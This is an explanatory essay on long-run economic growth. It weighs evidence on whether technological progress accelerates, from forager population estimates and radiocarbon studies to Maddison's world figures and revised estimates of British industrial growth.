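# Does technological progress accelerate? Long-run growth, Robin Hanson's growth modes and machine intelligence

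## What would it mean for technological progress to accelerate?

Technological progress is growth in what people can do with the labour, land and materials they have. Economists and historians disagree about whether it speeds up over the long run. The answer matters for forecasts, since a process that has sped up before might do so again. Most of the evidence consists of estimates of how long the world economy took to double in size. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, put the doubling time at about a quarter of a million years, or some ten thousand generations, when people lived by hunting and gathering, about 900 years once they farmed, and about 15 years under modern industry. The doubling time is now somewhat longer, at 20 to 23 years, based on the International Monetary Fund's estimate of 3.5% world growth in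 2025 and its forecast of 3.1% for 2026, as reported in Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). At that rate, someone who lives to 80 sees the economy double three or four times.

### Constant growth and rising growth

These estimates measure growth in world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Its growth rate is the percentage by which it rises in a year. Its doubling time is how long it takes to double at that rate, roughly 70 years divided by the percentage. A doubling time of 900 years means growth of less than 0.08% a year.

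Growth at a constant rate is exponential. The Roots of Progress' *Exponential growth is the baseline* gives a simple mechanism. If an economy puts a tenth of its resources into growth each year, and each unit invested returns 1.3 units, the economy grows 3% a year for as long as both numbers stay the same. The amount added each year increases, but the percentage and the doubling time remain constant. This is why economists compare percentage growth across periods rather than dollar increases.

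Growth is superexponential when the growth rate itself rises, so that doubling times shorten. Hyperbolic growth is a special case in which the growth rate rises as a power of the economy's size. The table compares two hypothetical economies that both start at size 1, growing at 1% a year with continuous compounding. The steady economy keeps growing at that rate, while the accelerating economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so it reaches 2% a year once the economy has doubled.

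| Size | Steady economy: growth rate | Steady economy: year reached | Accelerating economy: growth rate | Accelerating economy: year reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0 | 1% | 0 |
| 2 | 1% | 69 | 2% | 50 |
| 4 | 1% | 139 | 4% | 75 |
| 8 | 1% | 208 | 8% | 87.5 |
| 16 | 1% | 277 | 16% | 93.8 |
| 32 | 1% | 347 | 32% | 96.9 |

The accelerating economy takes 50 years to double the first time, 25 the second and 12.5 the third. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the total never passes 100 years, and the formula reaches infinity in year 100. No real economy can do that, so the formula must stop describing the economy before then. The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues made this point half in jest in 1960, when they fitted such a curve to world population and dated infinity to Friday 13 November 2026.

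Superexponential growth need not make output infinite at a finite date. If the growth rate doubled every century, regardless of the size of the economy, output would grow extremely fast but still be finite at every date.

The two economies in the table are also hard to tell apart at first. After 25 years the steady one has reached 1.28 and the accelerating one 1.33, a gap too small to detect given ordinary measurement errors. A few decades of data will rarely settle whether growth is steady or accelerating, which is the main reason to go back thousands of years, even though the records are far worse.

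"Technology is accelerating" can mean several things, and writers switch between them. Smartphones and gene editing show that technology is at a higher level than before, which would be true even if growth were constant or slowing. A stronger claim is that technology now grows faster, in percentage terms, than it did in some earlier age. A single jump in the growth rate at the Industrial Revolution, with steady growth ever since, would make that true. The strongest claim is that the percentage growth rate keeps rising, and only this claim describes continuing acceleration.

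World product has kept rising since the year 0, but its growth rate rose for most of that time and then stopped rising. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, lists in *Hyperbolic growth* how long each successive doubling took: about 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20. Hanson also found fairly steady growth in the economic historian Angus Maddison's figures for 1950 to 2003. He wrote in the IEEE Spectrum article that growth stayed steady despite enormous technical change, and that no single technology had much effect on it.

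The best-known popular case for acceleration comes from the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. His *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) claims that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and concludes that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Whether this is acceleration in percentage terms depends on what "rate" means. If it means the amount added per year, doubling every decade is ordinary exponential growth of about 7% a year, but if it means the percentage added per year, growth is superexponential. Kurzweil intends the second, which he calls "double" exponential growth, and his clearest evidence is computing. By his figures, computer speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

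That is real acceleration, but in one product, and a part can improve quickly while the whole gains little. Hanson observes that someone who replaces a personal computer with one twice as powerful usually notices only a small improvement in word processing.

### Why world product stands in for technology

Technology has no natural unit, so measuring it over ten thousand years requires indirect evidence. For most of that time the best evidence is the size of the population. The reasoning goes back to Thomas Malthus, the English economist who published his essay on population in 1798. Suppose that farmers in a valley adopt a better plough. Harvests rise, people eat better, more children survive and the population grows. The same land now has to feed more people, so food per person falls back towards subsistence, and population growth stops when it gets there. In a Malthusian economy like this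 one, people end up about as poor as before, and the lasting effect of better methods is a larger population.

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, relies on this link when he uses population, and then world product, to measure humanity's productive abilities. He says the link "seems" to have held but does not test it. David Roodman, writing for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, likewise assumes that most people lived barely above subsistence until 1800, so world product before then grew mostly because population did. His series starts in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people at $400 a year each in 1990 dollars, or a world product of $1.6 billion.

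The economic historian Brad DeLong, whose series Hanson and many others use, derived world product before modern statistics from population estimates, inferring income per person from how fast the population was growing. His series is therefore not independent of those estimates, and if the population figure for 3000 BCE is wrong, world product for 3000 BCE is wrong too. Population also changes for reasons that have little to do with invention. The Black Death cut world product even though people still knew how to farm, and settlers raise it by bringing old methods to empty land. Such effects can hide technological change over a few centuries, but they matter less over many thousands of years, because a population cannot keep multiplying on the same land with the same methods.

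After about 1800, the link between technology and population broke. Richer families came to have fewer children, and better methods raised incomes instead. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, according to Open Philanthropy's essay. If we still measured technology by population, we would conclude that progress had halved too. World product avoids this mistake because it multiplies population by income per person, so it works as a measure both before and after 1800.

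Output is still an imperfect measure of technological progress in the modern period, because it also rises when there are more workers and machines. Economists who want to measure technology alone therefore use total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Calculating it requires statistics on capital and hours worked, which do not exist for the Bronze Age.

World product also leaves things out, and the largest omission is probably new goods. Statisticians correct for inflation by comparing the price of the same good at two dates. They cannot do this for antibiotics from 1700 onward, because antibiotics did not exist then. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* uses the version of DeLong's series that does not adjust for the growing variety of goods. Quality improvements raise a similar problem, since a better lamp at the old price can look like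 no change. Both omissions matter most for recent centuries, when most new goods appeared, so the series probably understates how much faster modern growth is than ancient growth.

Measures of output also leave out knowledge that nobody has yet put to use. Hanson cites counts by the historian of science Derek de Solla Price in which the number of scientific journals doubles about every 15 years from around 1750. World product then took about a century to double. If journals are any guide to knowledge, knowledge was growing at a modern pace generations before output was.

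### Counting milestones

A more direct approach is to count inventions instead of measuring the economy, but the answer then depends heavily on what is counted. In de Solla Price's figures, "important" discoveries double every 20 years and the number of American engineers doubles every 10, and broader categories generally grow faster. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* reports that the physicist Jonathan Huebner found a peak in the rate of innovation in either 1873 or 1916, depending on the measure.

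Kurzweil prefers to count only major turning points. He writes that the first steps, such as sharp edges, fire and the wheel, took tens of thousands of years, while a major shift took only a century or two by the year 1000 and a few years by 2001. In a later talk, published in Edge's *THE INTELLIGENT UNIVERSE*, he granted that the rate of these shifts is harder to measure than the price of computing, but argued that the trend holds despite disagreements over details.

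Much of the data behind such charts comes from the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he pooled thirteen lists of major events since the big bang, 302 entries in all, and merged them into 28 "canonical" milestones. His sources included Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, the Encyclopaedia Britannica and a list by the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer. To turn dates into quantities, he defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumed that all the milestones are about equally important, which makes the complexity each one adds inversely proportional to the gap that follows it.

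Under that assumption, the result depends only on the spacing of the dates. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) lists 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to artificial intelligence. Agriculture and the first cities precede the next milestone by 4,620 years, while the Internet and genome sequencing precede theirs by 28. The formula therefore implies that the Internet and genome sequencing added 165 times as much complexity as agriculture and the first cities did, which few historians would accept.

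Bias towards recent events also affects the spacing. People know the recent past in more detail than the remote past. They group many separate domestications of plants and animals, spread over thousands of years, into a single entry called "agriculture", but give the twentieth century one entry for electricity and the aeroplane, another for the transistor and another for the Internet. Suppose someone picks one event from about 100,000 years ago, one from 10,000, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from 10. The gaps shrink tenfold at each step, so the formula yields a tenfold acceleration each time, whatever happened in history. Someone who made a list the same way in 1300 would have found progress accelerating towards a climax around 1300.

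Something like this happened in at least one of the lists. Sagan compressed the history of the universe into a single calendar year, and Modis noticed that in places Sagan seemed to pick events to fill the calendar, first month by month and later second by second, instead of following the spacing of the events.

Pooling many lists reduces the effect of individual authors' quirks, but it doesn't remove a bias they share. Modis used the spread between the lists to estimate his errors, and that spread measures only how much the authors disagree. If they all look back from the late twentieth century and see the recent past more clearly, they will agree, and the error bars will be small despite the bias.

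The lists were also not independent. In *The Singularity Myth*, a hostile review of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, Modis (2006) pointed out that Kurzweil's "15 independent sources" all came from Modis's own articles. One was the average of thirteen others, another consisted of Modis's own guesses, and a third had reached him without dates, which he supplied. Of the twelve outside lists in the 2002 paper, only Sagan's covered any of the twentieth century, so the steepest part of the curve rests largely on Modis's own choices. For the 2026 list, he checked his selection with Nobel laureates and other authorities, who share his vantage point.

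Modis and Kurzweil drew opposite conclusions from nearly the same data. Modis fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve, an S-shape whose growth speeds up and then slows, and in 2002 he preferred the logistic, at a confidence level of 70% against 30%. Four years later he wrote that there were too many uncertainties to take these fits seriously. The exponential fit implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and Modis's update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* reports that none appeared. That counts somewhat against Kurzweil, though Modis again decided what would qualify, and someone else might have accepted the smartphone as a milestone.

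His own forecast has a similar weakness. The 2002 fit put the peak rate of change at about 1990, and the 2026 fit puts it at 2023, the list's date for artificial intelligence. Both times the peak fell just after the last data point in the fit, so every point lay on the rising side and the predicted decline came from the choice of an S-curve. Recency bias would produce a peak that moves later in this way. A fairer test would compare lists drawn up in different centuries, to see whether events cluster around the same dates or around each compiler's own time.

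Population figures for the distant past are also rough, but researchers can check them against evidence that doesn't depend on a historian's judgement. Ancient China and Rome took censuses, and geneticists can estimate the size of early human populations from the DNA of people alive today.

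## How fast did foragers and early farmers advance?

Researchers infer population sizes before the first censuses from indirect evidence, such as genetic variation in living people or the number of old hearths found. Their estimates show extremely slow growth for most of the human past, but differ on when growth sped up and how much farming contributed.

### Estimating a population nobody counted

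Genetic evidence goes back furthest. Small populations lose genetic variety over generations, so the variety left today gives some idea of how many ancestors people had. In *Population bottlenecks and Pleistocene human evolution*, Hawks, Hunley and colleagues (2000) combined genetic data with fossils and archaeology, and placed a bottleneck, a period of very small numbers, at about two million years ago. Hanson bases his figure of about 10,000 people at that date on their work. According to The University Record's *Study puts 'Eve theory' of human evolution to rest*, their data did not rule out steady exponential growth from then through the ice ages.

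That is weak support for steady growth, because many less regular histories might fit the same data equally well. Geneticists also estimate the number of breeding adults, which is smaller than the number of people, and they see only lineages that left descendants. John Hawks, the lead author, thought the study had disproved the theory that modern humans arose recently in Africa and replaced everyone else. Ancient DNA has since shown that modern humans from Africa did replace most other humans, so living people's genes hold little information about the earlier inhabitants of Europe and Asia.

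Hanson's forager doubling time of 224,000 years depends almost entirely on three population figures: 10,000 at 2 million BCE, half a million at 750,000 BCE and about 4 million at 10,000 BCE. Population doubles every 220,000 years between the first two and every 250,000 years between the last two. How steady this growth looks depends on the date of the middle figure, which is an estimate for some time between 1 million and 500,000 BCE. Hanson used the midpoint. The growth rate would have fallen by nearly half between the two periods if the date were 1 million BCE, and risen by about 60% if it were 500,000 BCE.

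DeLong had relied on even rougher figures from a 1960 article by the ecologist Edward Deevey. For each stage of culture, Deevey multiplied an assumed number of people per square kilometre by the area he thought they occupied, so an error in either assumption causes a proportional error in the total. Hanson dropped these figures because he considered them forty-year-old speculation from a single source.

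From 10,000 BCE onward, DeLong's series uses Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). Such figures for prehistory are mostly informed judgement. Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020) write in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?* that researchers usually assume the prehistoric part of a global population curve instead of inferring it from data. A newer global database lists an error of 100% for its own estimates for the period from 12,000 to 2,000 years ago.

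If one endpoint is wrong by a factor of two, the average growth rate over 10,000 years changes by only 0.007 percentage points. Over 1,000 years it changes by 0.07 points, which is about as large as the whole growth rate Hanson gives for farmers. Figures this uncertain can therefore be used to estimate average growth over the last 10,000 years, but they are a poor guide to when growth accelerated.

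### Stone tools and the "human revolution"

Stone tools provide evidence about technology that doesn't depend on population estimates. The earliest well-known kind, the Oldowan, consists mainly of sharp flakes struck from cobbles. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* estimates that it began between 3.15 and 3.44 million years ago. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, looked for gaps between the dates of African Oldowan sites and found none long enough to suggest that toolmakers had lost the skill. Toolmakers seem to have kept it for a very long time while adding very little to it.

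In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity*, Paige and Perreault (2024) measured how little stone toolmaking advanced by counting the separate steps in making each tool. Their sample covered 62 tool-making sequences from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology*. Until 1.8 million years ago, the sequences had two to four steps. A 2.6-million-year-old flake from Ethiopia, for example, took three. Over the next 1.2 million years, the longest sequence reached seven steps. After about 600,000 years ago, some had as many as 18.

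Paige and Perreault also asked when toolmakers began to build on the discoveries of earlier generations. They compared ancient tools with tools made by other primates and tools from stone-working experiments, which took between one and six steps to make, according to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024). Ancient tools clearly exceeded what toolmakers could achieve without inherited knowledge only after about 600,000 years ago. Hearths, controlled fire and wooden structures also appear in that broad period.

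These results are hard to reconcile with a single steady rate of forager progress. At Hanson's rate, human capacity would have grown about fortyfold between 1.8 million and 600,000 years ago, while the longest known toolmaking sequence went from four steps to seven. Both measures could still be right, since the number of steps doesn't measure output, and early humans could multiply by spreading into new land with old tools. In that case, much of the early population growth would reflect settlement rather than invention. The tool data are also sparse, with only 62 sequences for three million years, and if younger sites are better represented, the longest known sequence will tend to be young as well.

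Many archaeologists used to place the decisive change much later, at about 50,000 years ago. Art, ornaments and finely worked bone tools became common in Europe fairly quickly around then, although people with modern skeletons had already lived in Africa for well over 50,000 years. Richard Klein suggested that a genetic change in the brain ended the delay, perhaps by making fully modern language possible.

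Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks (2000), in *The revolution that wasn't*, argued that this burst was an illusion created by looking at Europe. They traced modern behaviour, including creativity, back some 300,000 years in Africa. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson treats the gradual account as a test of his growth modes and quotes a *Science* report of later finds that support it. Hunters in South Africa made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than archaeologists had thought, and people at a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan left artefacts typical of much later sites.

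The gradual account explains the European evidence well. Modern humans came to Europe from elsewhere, and the arrival of migrants with a full set of skills will look like a sudden revolution to anyone who digs only where they arrived. But the early African finds are few and scattered, so they show that a practice existed but can't show how common it was. A long, patchy beginning followed by much wider use after 50,000 years ago would fit both sets of finds. Neither side's evidence gives a percentage growth rate.

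### The slow start of farming

*Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis* recounts that people domesticated plants and animals independently in about a dozen places. They did so within a few thousand years, after a far longer period without any domestication, which suggests a common cause, and climate is the obvious candidate. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* describes how the violent climate swings of the ice age subsided fairly abruptly after 11,700 years ago, while the world became warmer and wetter and atmospheric carbon dioxide rose, all of which helps crops.

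Farming took over slowly even where it began. In the Near East, roughly one to three thousand years passed between the first cultivation of wild cereals and fully domesticated crops. People in Mexico grew maize about 9,000 years ago but came to depend on it only four or five thousand years later. In *A model of long-term population growth*, Freeman, Gil and colleagues (2024) offer a reason for such delays. Adding a few crops to a foraging diet takes little effort, while intensive farming takes a lot of effort before it produces a return. A community may therefore turn to intensive farming only when foraging and a few crops no longer feed it. Anyone looking for an effect of "the" agricultural revolution on growth therefore has to choose between dates thousands of years apart.

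Health seems to have got worse when people took up farming. DeLong (2026) writes in *WEEK 2*, notes for a graduate course in economic history, that people who took up wheat, rice and maize became "shorter, sicker, and more unequal". Skeletons from cemeteries suggest that women had about two more children each during the change to farming. The population would have exploded within a few generations if death rates had stayed the same. It did not, so many more people must have been dying young.

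Evidence on income is much scarcer. DeLong describes the farming age as Malthusian, but his income estimates can't test that because he inferred them from population growth. If farmers lived worse than foragers, population also overstates the technical gain, because part of the increase in population came from everyone getting by on less.

### What radiocarbon dates show

Archaeologists can now use radiocarbon dates to track population within a single region. A laboratory can date charcoal, bone or nutshells by how much of their carbon-14 has decayed. Researchers collect thousands of dates from a region, convert each into a range of probable calendar years and add up the ranges. If more people leave more datable rubbish, the height of the combined curve tracks population. The curve gives only relative size, so it can show that a population doubled but not how many people there were.

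Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, applied the method to Wyoming and Colorado, where people lived by foraging. They started with 7,986 radiocarbon dates, discarded 86 with very large measurement errors and adjusted the curve for older material that had decayed or washed away. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, the population grew by an average of 0.041% a year (with a stated error of 0.003 percentage points), doubling about every 1,700 years.

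They then compared this with published rates from elsewhere. European societies that were farming or adopting it had grown at about the same pace. So had people in North America as a whole (0.05%) and Australia (about 0.04%), and separate world population estimates gave 0.043%. Zahid and colleagues concluded that long-run growth had depended on something common to the whole species, such as global climate or human biology, and not on how people got their food. Bettinger (2016), in *Prehistoric hunter–gatherer population growth rates rival those of agriculturalists*, a commentary on their paper, accepted that the foragers' growth was comparable.

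Studies with a closer focus find that farming did speed up population growth, at least for a while. *Regional population collapse followed initial agriculture booms in mid-Holocene Europe* (Shennan, Downey and colleagues, 2013) tracked population between 8,000 and 4,000 years ago. Ten of its twelve regions had large rises, large falls or both, according to Science News' *Ancient farming populations went boom, then bust*, and the timing did not match known changes in climate. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (Downey, Bocaege and colleagues, 2014) checked the method against cemeteries, where a high proportion of young skeletons indicates a growing population with many births. The population estimates and the cemetery data both showed faster growth after farming arrived, and the two were correlated.

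Similar surges occurred elsewhere. In the central Mediterranean, *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* uses 5,263 dates from 1,330 sites and finds growth from about 8,100 years ago, a peak around 7,500 years ago and then a thousand-year decline. On the Japanese island of Kyushu, growth changed markedly about a century after rice farming began, according to *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models*. The researcher Ben Garfinkel has drawn on such regional surges in the debate over whether growth accelerates continuously.

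In eastern North America, by contrast, population grew quickly before people domesticated plants. Archaeology's *Study Suggests Population Growth Spurred Plant Domestication* (2016) reports that Brian Codding and Elic Weitzel of the University of Utah used more than 3,500 dates and found that population nearly doubled about 6,900 years ago and kept growing fast until 5,200 years ago. People there domesticated plants only about 5,000 years ago. Crowding may have led them to farm, in which case faster growth was a cause of farming as well as a result.

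### How far to trust the dates

More dates from a period do not necessarily mean that more people lived then. *Dendrochronological dates confirm a Late Prehistoric population decline in the American Southwest* describes three biases that the archaeologist John Rick identified. People may create more datable material per person at some times than at others, less of it survives from older periods, and archaeologists choose what to dig and date. *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society* notes that dates may also track a society's energy use, which would make a richer society look more populous than it was.

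Correcting these problems creates new ones. Well-funded research projects may date dozens of samples from one site, so Shennan's team grouped dates from the same site that were close together in time. *Modifiable reporting unit problems and time series of long-term human activity* points out that this treats every site as equally large. A farming village then counts for no more than a small camp, which would tend to hide growth among farmers. Zahid and colleagues gave each of their Wyoming and Colorado dates equal weight, so their comparison with Shennan's European farmers relies on two different procedures.

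The small margin of error that Zahid and colleagues state is also misleading. Without the adjustment for lost material, they obtained growth of 0.053% instead of 0.041%, a difference four times as large as that margin. The estimate still suggests very slow growth, but it is too imprecise to distinguish rates that differ by a quarter.

Tallavaara and Jørgensen raise a deeper problem about what the curves measure. Anthropologists who have counted living foragers usually find growth of 1% to 3% a year. At those rates, 100 people would become billions in less than 2,000 years, so bursts of growth must have alternated with crashes. Tax records of the Sámi in northern Norway and Finland from the sixteenth to the eighteenth century show this pattern. One community group in Finland grew quickly and then collapsed between 1645 and 1655, amid complaints of hunger and scarce game.

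Tallavaara and Jørgensen tested whether radiocarbon dates could reveal such cycles by simulating a forager population that rose and fell every 50 to 100 years. They drew 5,000 dates from it, added realistic errors and built the usual curve. The cycles disappeared, leaving only the long-run average, which followed the amount of food the simulated environment could supply. Losing the cycles is a limited problem for measuring technology, which relies on the long-run average. But since that average followed the food supply, it remains unclear whether Wyoming's foragers multiplied because they got better at foraging or because the land grew more productive after the ice age.

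The cycles also make it hard to compare growth rates measured over different lengths of time. The table lists rates that Tallavaara and Jørgensen collected, followed by Hanson's forager estimate.

| Foraging population | Period | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ache, Paraguay | 1930–1970 | 2% |
| Agta, Philippines | 1950–1965 | 1.4% |
| Kuril Islands, north-west Pacific | 2,500–2,000 years ago | 0.2% |
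| Wyoming and Colorado | 13,000–6,000 years ago | 0.04% |
| All humans (Hanson) | 2 million years ago until farming | 0.0003% |

Growth rates measured over centuries or millennia are far lower than those measured over a few decades, because booms and crashes cancel out. This could explain part of the apparent acceleration from foragers to farmers, since Hanson averages forager growth over two million years and farmer growth over several thousand. The foragers of Wyoming and Colorado, measured over a period closer in length to the farmers', grew more than a hundred times as fast as his forager average. They may have been recovering from the ice age, and earlier foragers may have had similar periods of growth that later crashes reversed.

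### A higher level or a faster rate?

Suppose farming allows a region to feed ten times as many people, and its population takes 2,000 years to reach the new limit. Annual population growth rises by about 0.12 percentage points during those years and then returns to its old rate, so farming raises the level of population without changing its long-run growth rate. The booms in Europe and the Mediterranean look like temporary increases of this kind, in which population also overshot the new limit. Because farming started in many places and spread for thousands of years, a series of such increases could keep world growth high for millennia even if no region's long-run rate had changed.

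World population estimates do show growth speeding up. *Global population* fits compiled figures with two rates, 0.011% a year from 10,000 to about 4800 BCE and 0.067% from then until about 800 BCE. Zahid and colleagues fitted a single line to their world data, so their fit can't show a change of pace. If the population was 4 million in 10,000 BCE, constant growth of 0.04% a year gives about 220 million in the year 1, while the two rates give about 170 million if the second lasts until then. Both totals fall within the range of historians' estimates for that date.

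The paths differ most in the middle of the period. In 4800 BCE, the two-speed path has about 7 million people and the constant path about 32 million. That gap is larger than a 100% error, so a sound estimate for that date would be strong evidence for one path over the other. Existing world figures are closer to the lower number, but researchers mostly assumed them. The radiocarbon series that Zahid and colleagues compared come from North America, Australia and Europe, so they provide little evidence about the Near East, India and China, where many of the early farmers lived.

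Farmers must have pulled ahead eventually, since by 1500 they vastly outnumbered foragers. The forager growth in Wyoming and Colorado stopped about 6,000 years ago, and numbers there later fell, though Zahid and colleagues found no such pause across North America as a whole. In Europe, by contrast, population continued to boom and bust while trending upward, according to *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe*. *Tracing long-term demographic changes* finds a major rise in population there from about 3500 BCE and links it to the plough, the wheel and the wagon, which came long after the first crops.

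This suggests how farming could have raised the long-run growth rate as well as the level of population. In Freeman and colleagues' model, population can keep growing over thousands of years if the climate keeps improving or people keep finding ways to get more food. In a stable climate, population levels off when people run out of new methods. Early farmers had yet to adopt irrigation, ploughs, manure and better seed, while foragers probably had fewer improvements left. There is strong evidence that farming raised the number of people the land could support, and that growth often surged when farming arrived. Farming could plausibly also have made growth permanently faster from about 5000 BCE onwards, but the case for this depends heavily on world population totals that nobody has measured. There is little sign that the first farmers, several thousand years earlier, had any lasting effect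 on the growth rate.

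## How sharply did growth rise with the Industrial Revolution?

Historians know far more about growth in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries than about growth among the first farmers, because tax offices, parishes and employers left written records. Nearly all historians accept that growth rose, but they disagree about how fast it rose and whether it had already been rising for centuries.

### World population and income from the year 1 to 1900

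Most long-run figures come from Angus Maddison or from the Maddison Project, a group of economic historians who have continued his work since 2010. The current release, Bolt and van Zanden's *Maddison Project Database 2023* (2024), covers 169 countries but has no regional or world estimates before 1820. For earlier years, Our World in Data's *Global average GDP per capita over the long run* (2025) applies the growth rates in Maddison's last dataset, from 2010. The table gives rounded figures from that dataset, with income in 1990 dollars, and the growth they imply.

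| Year | Population (millions) | Income per person | Annual growth of world product since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 230 | $470 | – |
| 1000 | 270 | $450 | 0.01% |
| 1500 | 440 | $570 | 0.14% |
| 1600 | 560 | $600 | 0.29% |
| 1700 | 600 | $620 | 0.11% |
| 1820 | 1,040 | $670 | 0.5% |
| 1870 | 1,280 | $870 | 0.9% |
| 1900 | 1,560 | $1,260 | 1.9% |

World economic output grew faster in most periods than in the one before, though not in the seventeenth century. Income per person barely rose until 1820. Between 1820 and 2020 it increased by 1,271%, or nearly fourteenfold, according to the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024).

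Most of the early figures are later estimates. Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* (2025) includes a warning from the Maddison Project that no official statistics fully cover output before 1900. A few medieval and early modern tax surveys allow proper single-year estimates for England in 1086, Tuscany in 1427 and Holland in 1514. For most other places, researchers infer income from wages and the share of people living in towns. The Project now has close to 2,800 estimates for years before 1820, compared with 158 in Maddison's original dataset, but they cluster in a few countries. *Augmenting the availability of historical GDP per capita estimates through machine learning* reports that only 11 European countries have a figure for 1750, and only five have one for the 1300s.

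Bolt and van Zanden (2013), in *The First Update of the Maddison Project*, sorted the estimates into four grades: official statistics, reconstructions from a broad range of data, inferences from indirect signs, and guesses. Their Roman figures rest on little evidence. They started from a published estimate of $600 to $800 per person for the whole empire, then assigned the top of that range to Italy, the bottom to Spain and Gaul, and the middle to the eastern provinces.

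The world averages before 1820 depend even more on assumption. According to a DeLong paper on Equitable Growth's site, Maddison preferred to assume that income per person stayed constant from 1500 to 1820 in Asia and Africa, where most of the world's people lived. In the OECD's *The World Economy*, Maddison called his earlier world figures back to 1500 a "rough aggregate estimate". He had compiled them mainly to emphasise how much growth accelerated afterwards.

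Later research has made the rise in world income growth look sharper. Maddison put Western Europe's income in 1500 at $771 per person, while Bolt and van Zanden found an average of $1,255 across the six countries with data. Since their figure for 1820 is nearly $1,400, the estimate of growth over those three centuries falls from about 0.14% a year to about 0.03%. In India, income per person seems to have fallen from $793 in 1600 to $648 in 1800. If these revisions are right, the world average may hardly have risen before 1820.

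### How sudden was the British take-off?

Britain industrialised first and has some of the best records. In 1960 the economist Walt Rostow dated Britain's "take-off into self-sustained growth" to the two decades after 1783. Estimates that Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published in 1962 seemed to support him. They put total output growth at about 0.7% a year between 1760 and 1780, 2.1% over the next two decades and 3.1% between 1801 and 1831.

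In the 1980s Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley revised these rates down, largely by correcting the weights of different industries. Cotton grew very fast, but it began as a small industry, and older indices gave it too much weight. If cotton output grows by 8% a year and the rest of industry by 1%, industry as a whole grows by 1.7% when cotton has a tenth of the weight and by 3.1% when it has three-tenths. Crafts estimated that total output grew by 1.3% a year between 1780 and 1801 and by 2.0% a year between 1801 and 1831. Because population was growing quickly, income per person rose by only about 0.5% a year in the later period, a third of the older estimate.

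A lower estimate of growth during the Industrial Revolution implies that Britain was richer before it. Historians know roughly how large the economy was in the mid-nineteenth century, so working backwards at a lower growth rate gives a higher starting point. Some of Britain's growth must therefore have come before 1760.

To date the rise in growth, Stephen Broadberry and his colleagues reconstructed output from 1270 to 1870, sector by sector, and published the full results in 2015. For farming they used manorial accounts and later farm records, for industry the output of goods such as tin, cloth and iron, and for services indirect signs such as the growth of towns. Bolt and van Zanden used a version of this reconstruction in which English income per person rises from $919 in 1348 to $2,200 in 1800. They concluded that the Industrial Revolution was "not a sudden break" but continued a growth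 record going back to the late Middle Ages.

Growth seems less continuous in their own figures. English income per person rose by about 30% between 1348 and 1400, but this is weak evidence about technology because the rise came from the Black Death, which left fewer people to share the same land. Income then barely changed for two centuries, from $1,205 in 1400 to $1,167 in 1600. It grew persistently only after 1600, by 0.3% a year in the seventeenth century and 0.4% in the eighteenth.

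### When did productivity begin to grow?

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, a paper they revised in 2024, tried to separate better technology from the effects of plague. They used wages and population, which are among the best-recorded series for medieval England. With technology unchanged, more workers on the same land mean lower wages. In their simplest model:

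log of the wage = constant + log of productivity − α × log of the number of workers

α measures how strongly a larger population lowers wages. The estimate of 0.70 comes from the Black Death, by comparing wages and population in the 1340s with those in the 1360s. At that value, halving the population raises wages by about 62% with no change in productivity. Any change in wages that population can't explain counts as a change in productivity.

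Between 1300 and 1450 the English population halved and wages rose. Then population recovered and wages fell, until by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If productivity had improved in the meantime, the same number of people would have earned more. During the seventeenth century wages and population began to rise together for the first time. The model's most likely date for the start of productivity growth is 1600, but this is uncertain. The simple model gives a 60% chance that growth began before 1640 and a 73% chance that it began before 1680.

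Productivity then grew by 4% a decade until 1810 and by 19% a decade afterwards. Most of this jump disappears in the fuller model, which first separates out the growth of buildings, machines and other capital. This reduces the two rates to 3% and 16%. The model then allows for land becoming less important. Before steam, people got most of their energy from land, as firewood and as food for workers and horses. Coal removed that limit on energy, so a growing population no longer pushed wages down as hard. By this estimate, a 1% increase in land would have raised output by 0.54% before 1760, but by only 0.29% in 1860. With both adjustments, productivity grew by 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800 and by 5% from 1810 to 1860.

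The table gives the British estimates as annual rates. The estimates measure different things, so the table is meant for comparing periods within each row.

| Estimate | Measure | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Deane and Cole | Total output | 0.7% (1760–1780), 2.1% (1780–1801), 3.1% (1801–1831) |
| Crafts | Total output | 0.7% (1760–1780), 1.3% (1780–1801), 2.0% (1801–1831) |
| Broadberry and colleagues | Income per person | 0% (1400–1600), 0.3% (1600–1700), 0.4% (1700–1800), about 0.7% (1800–1850) |
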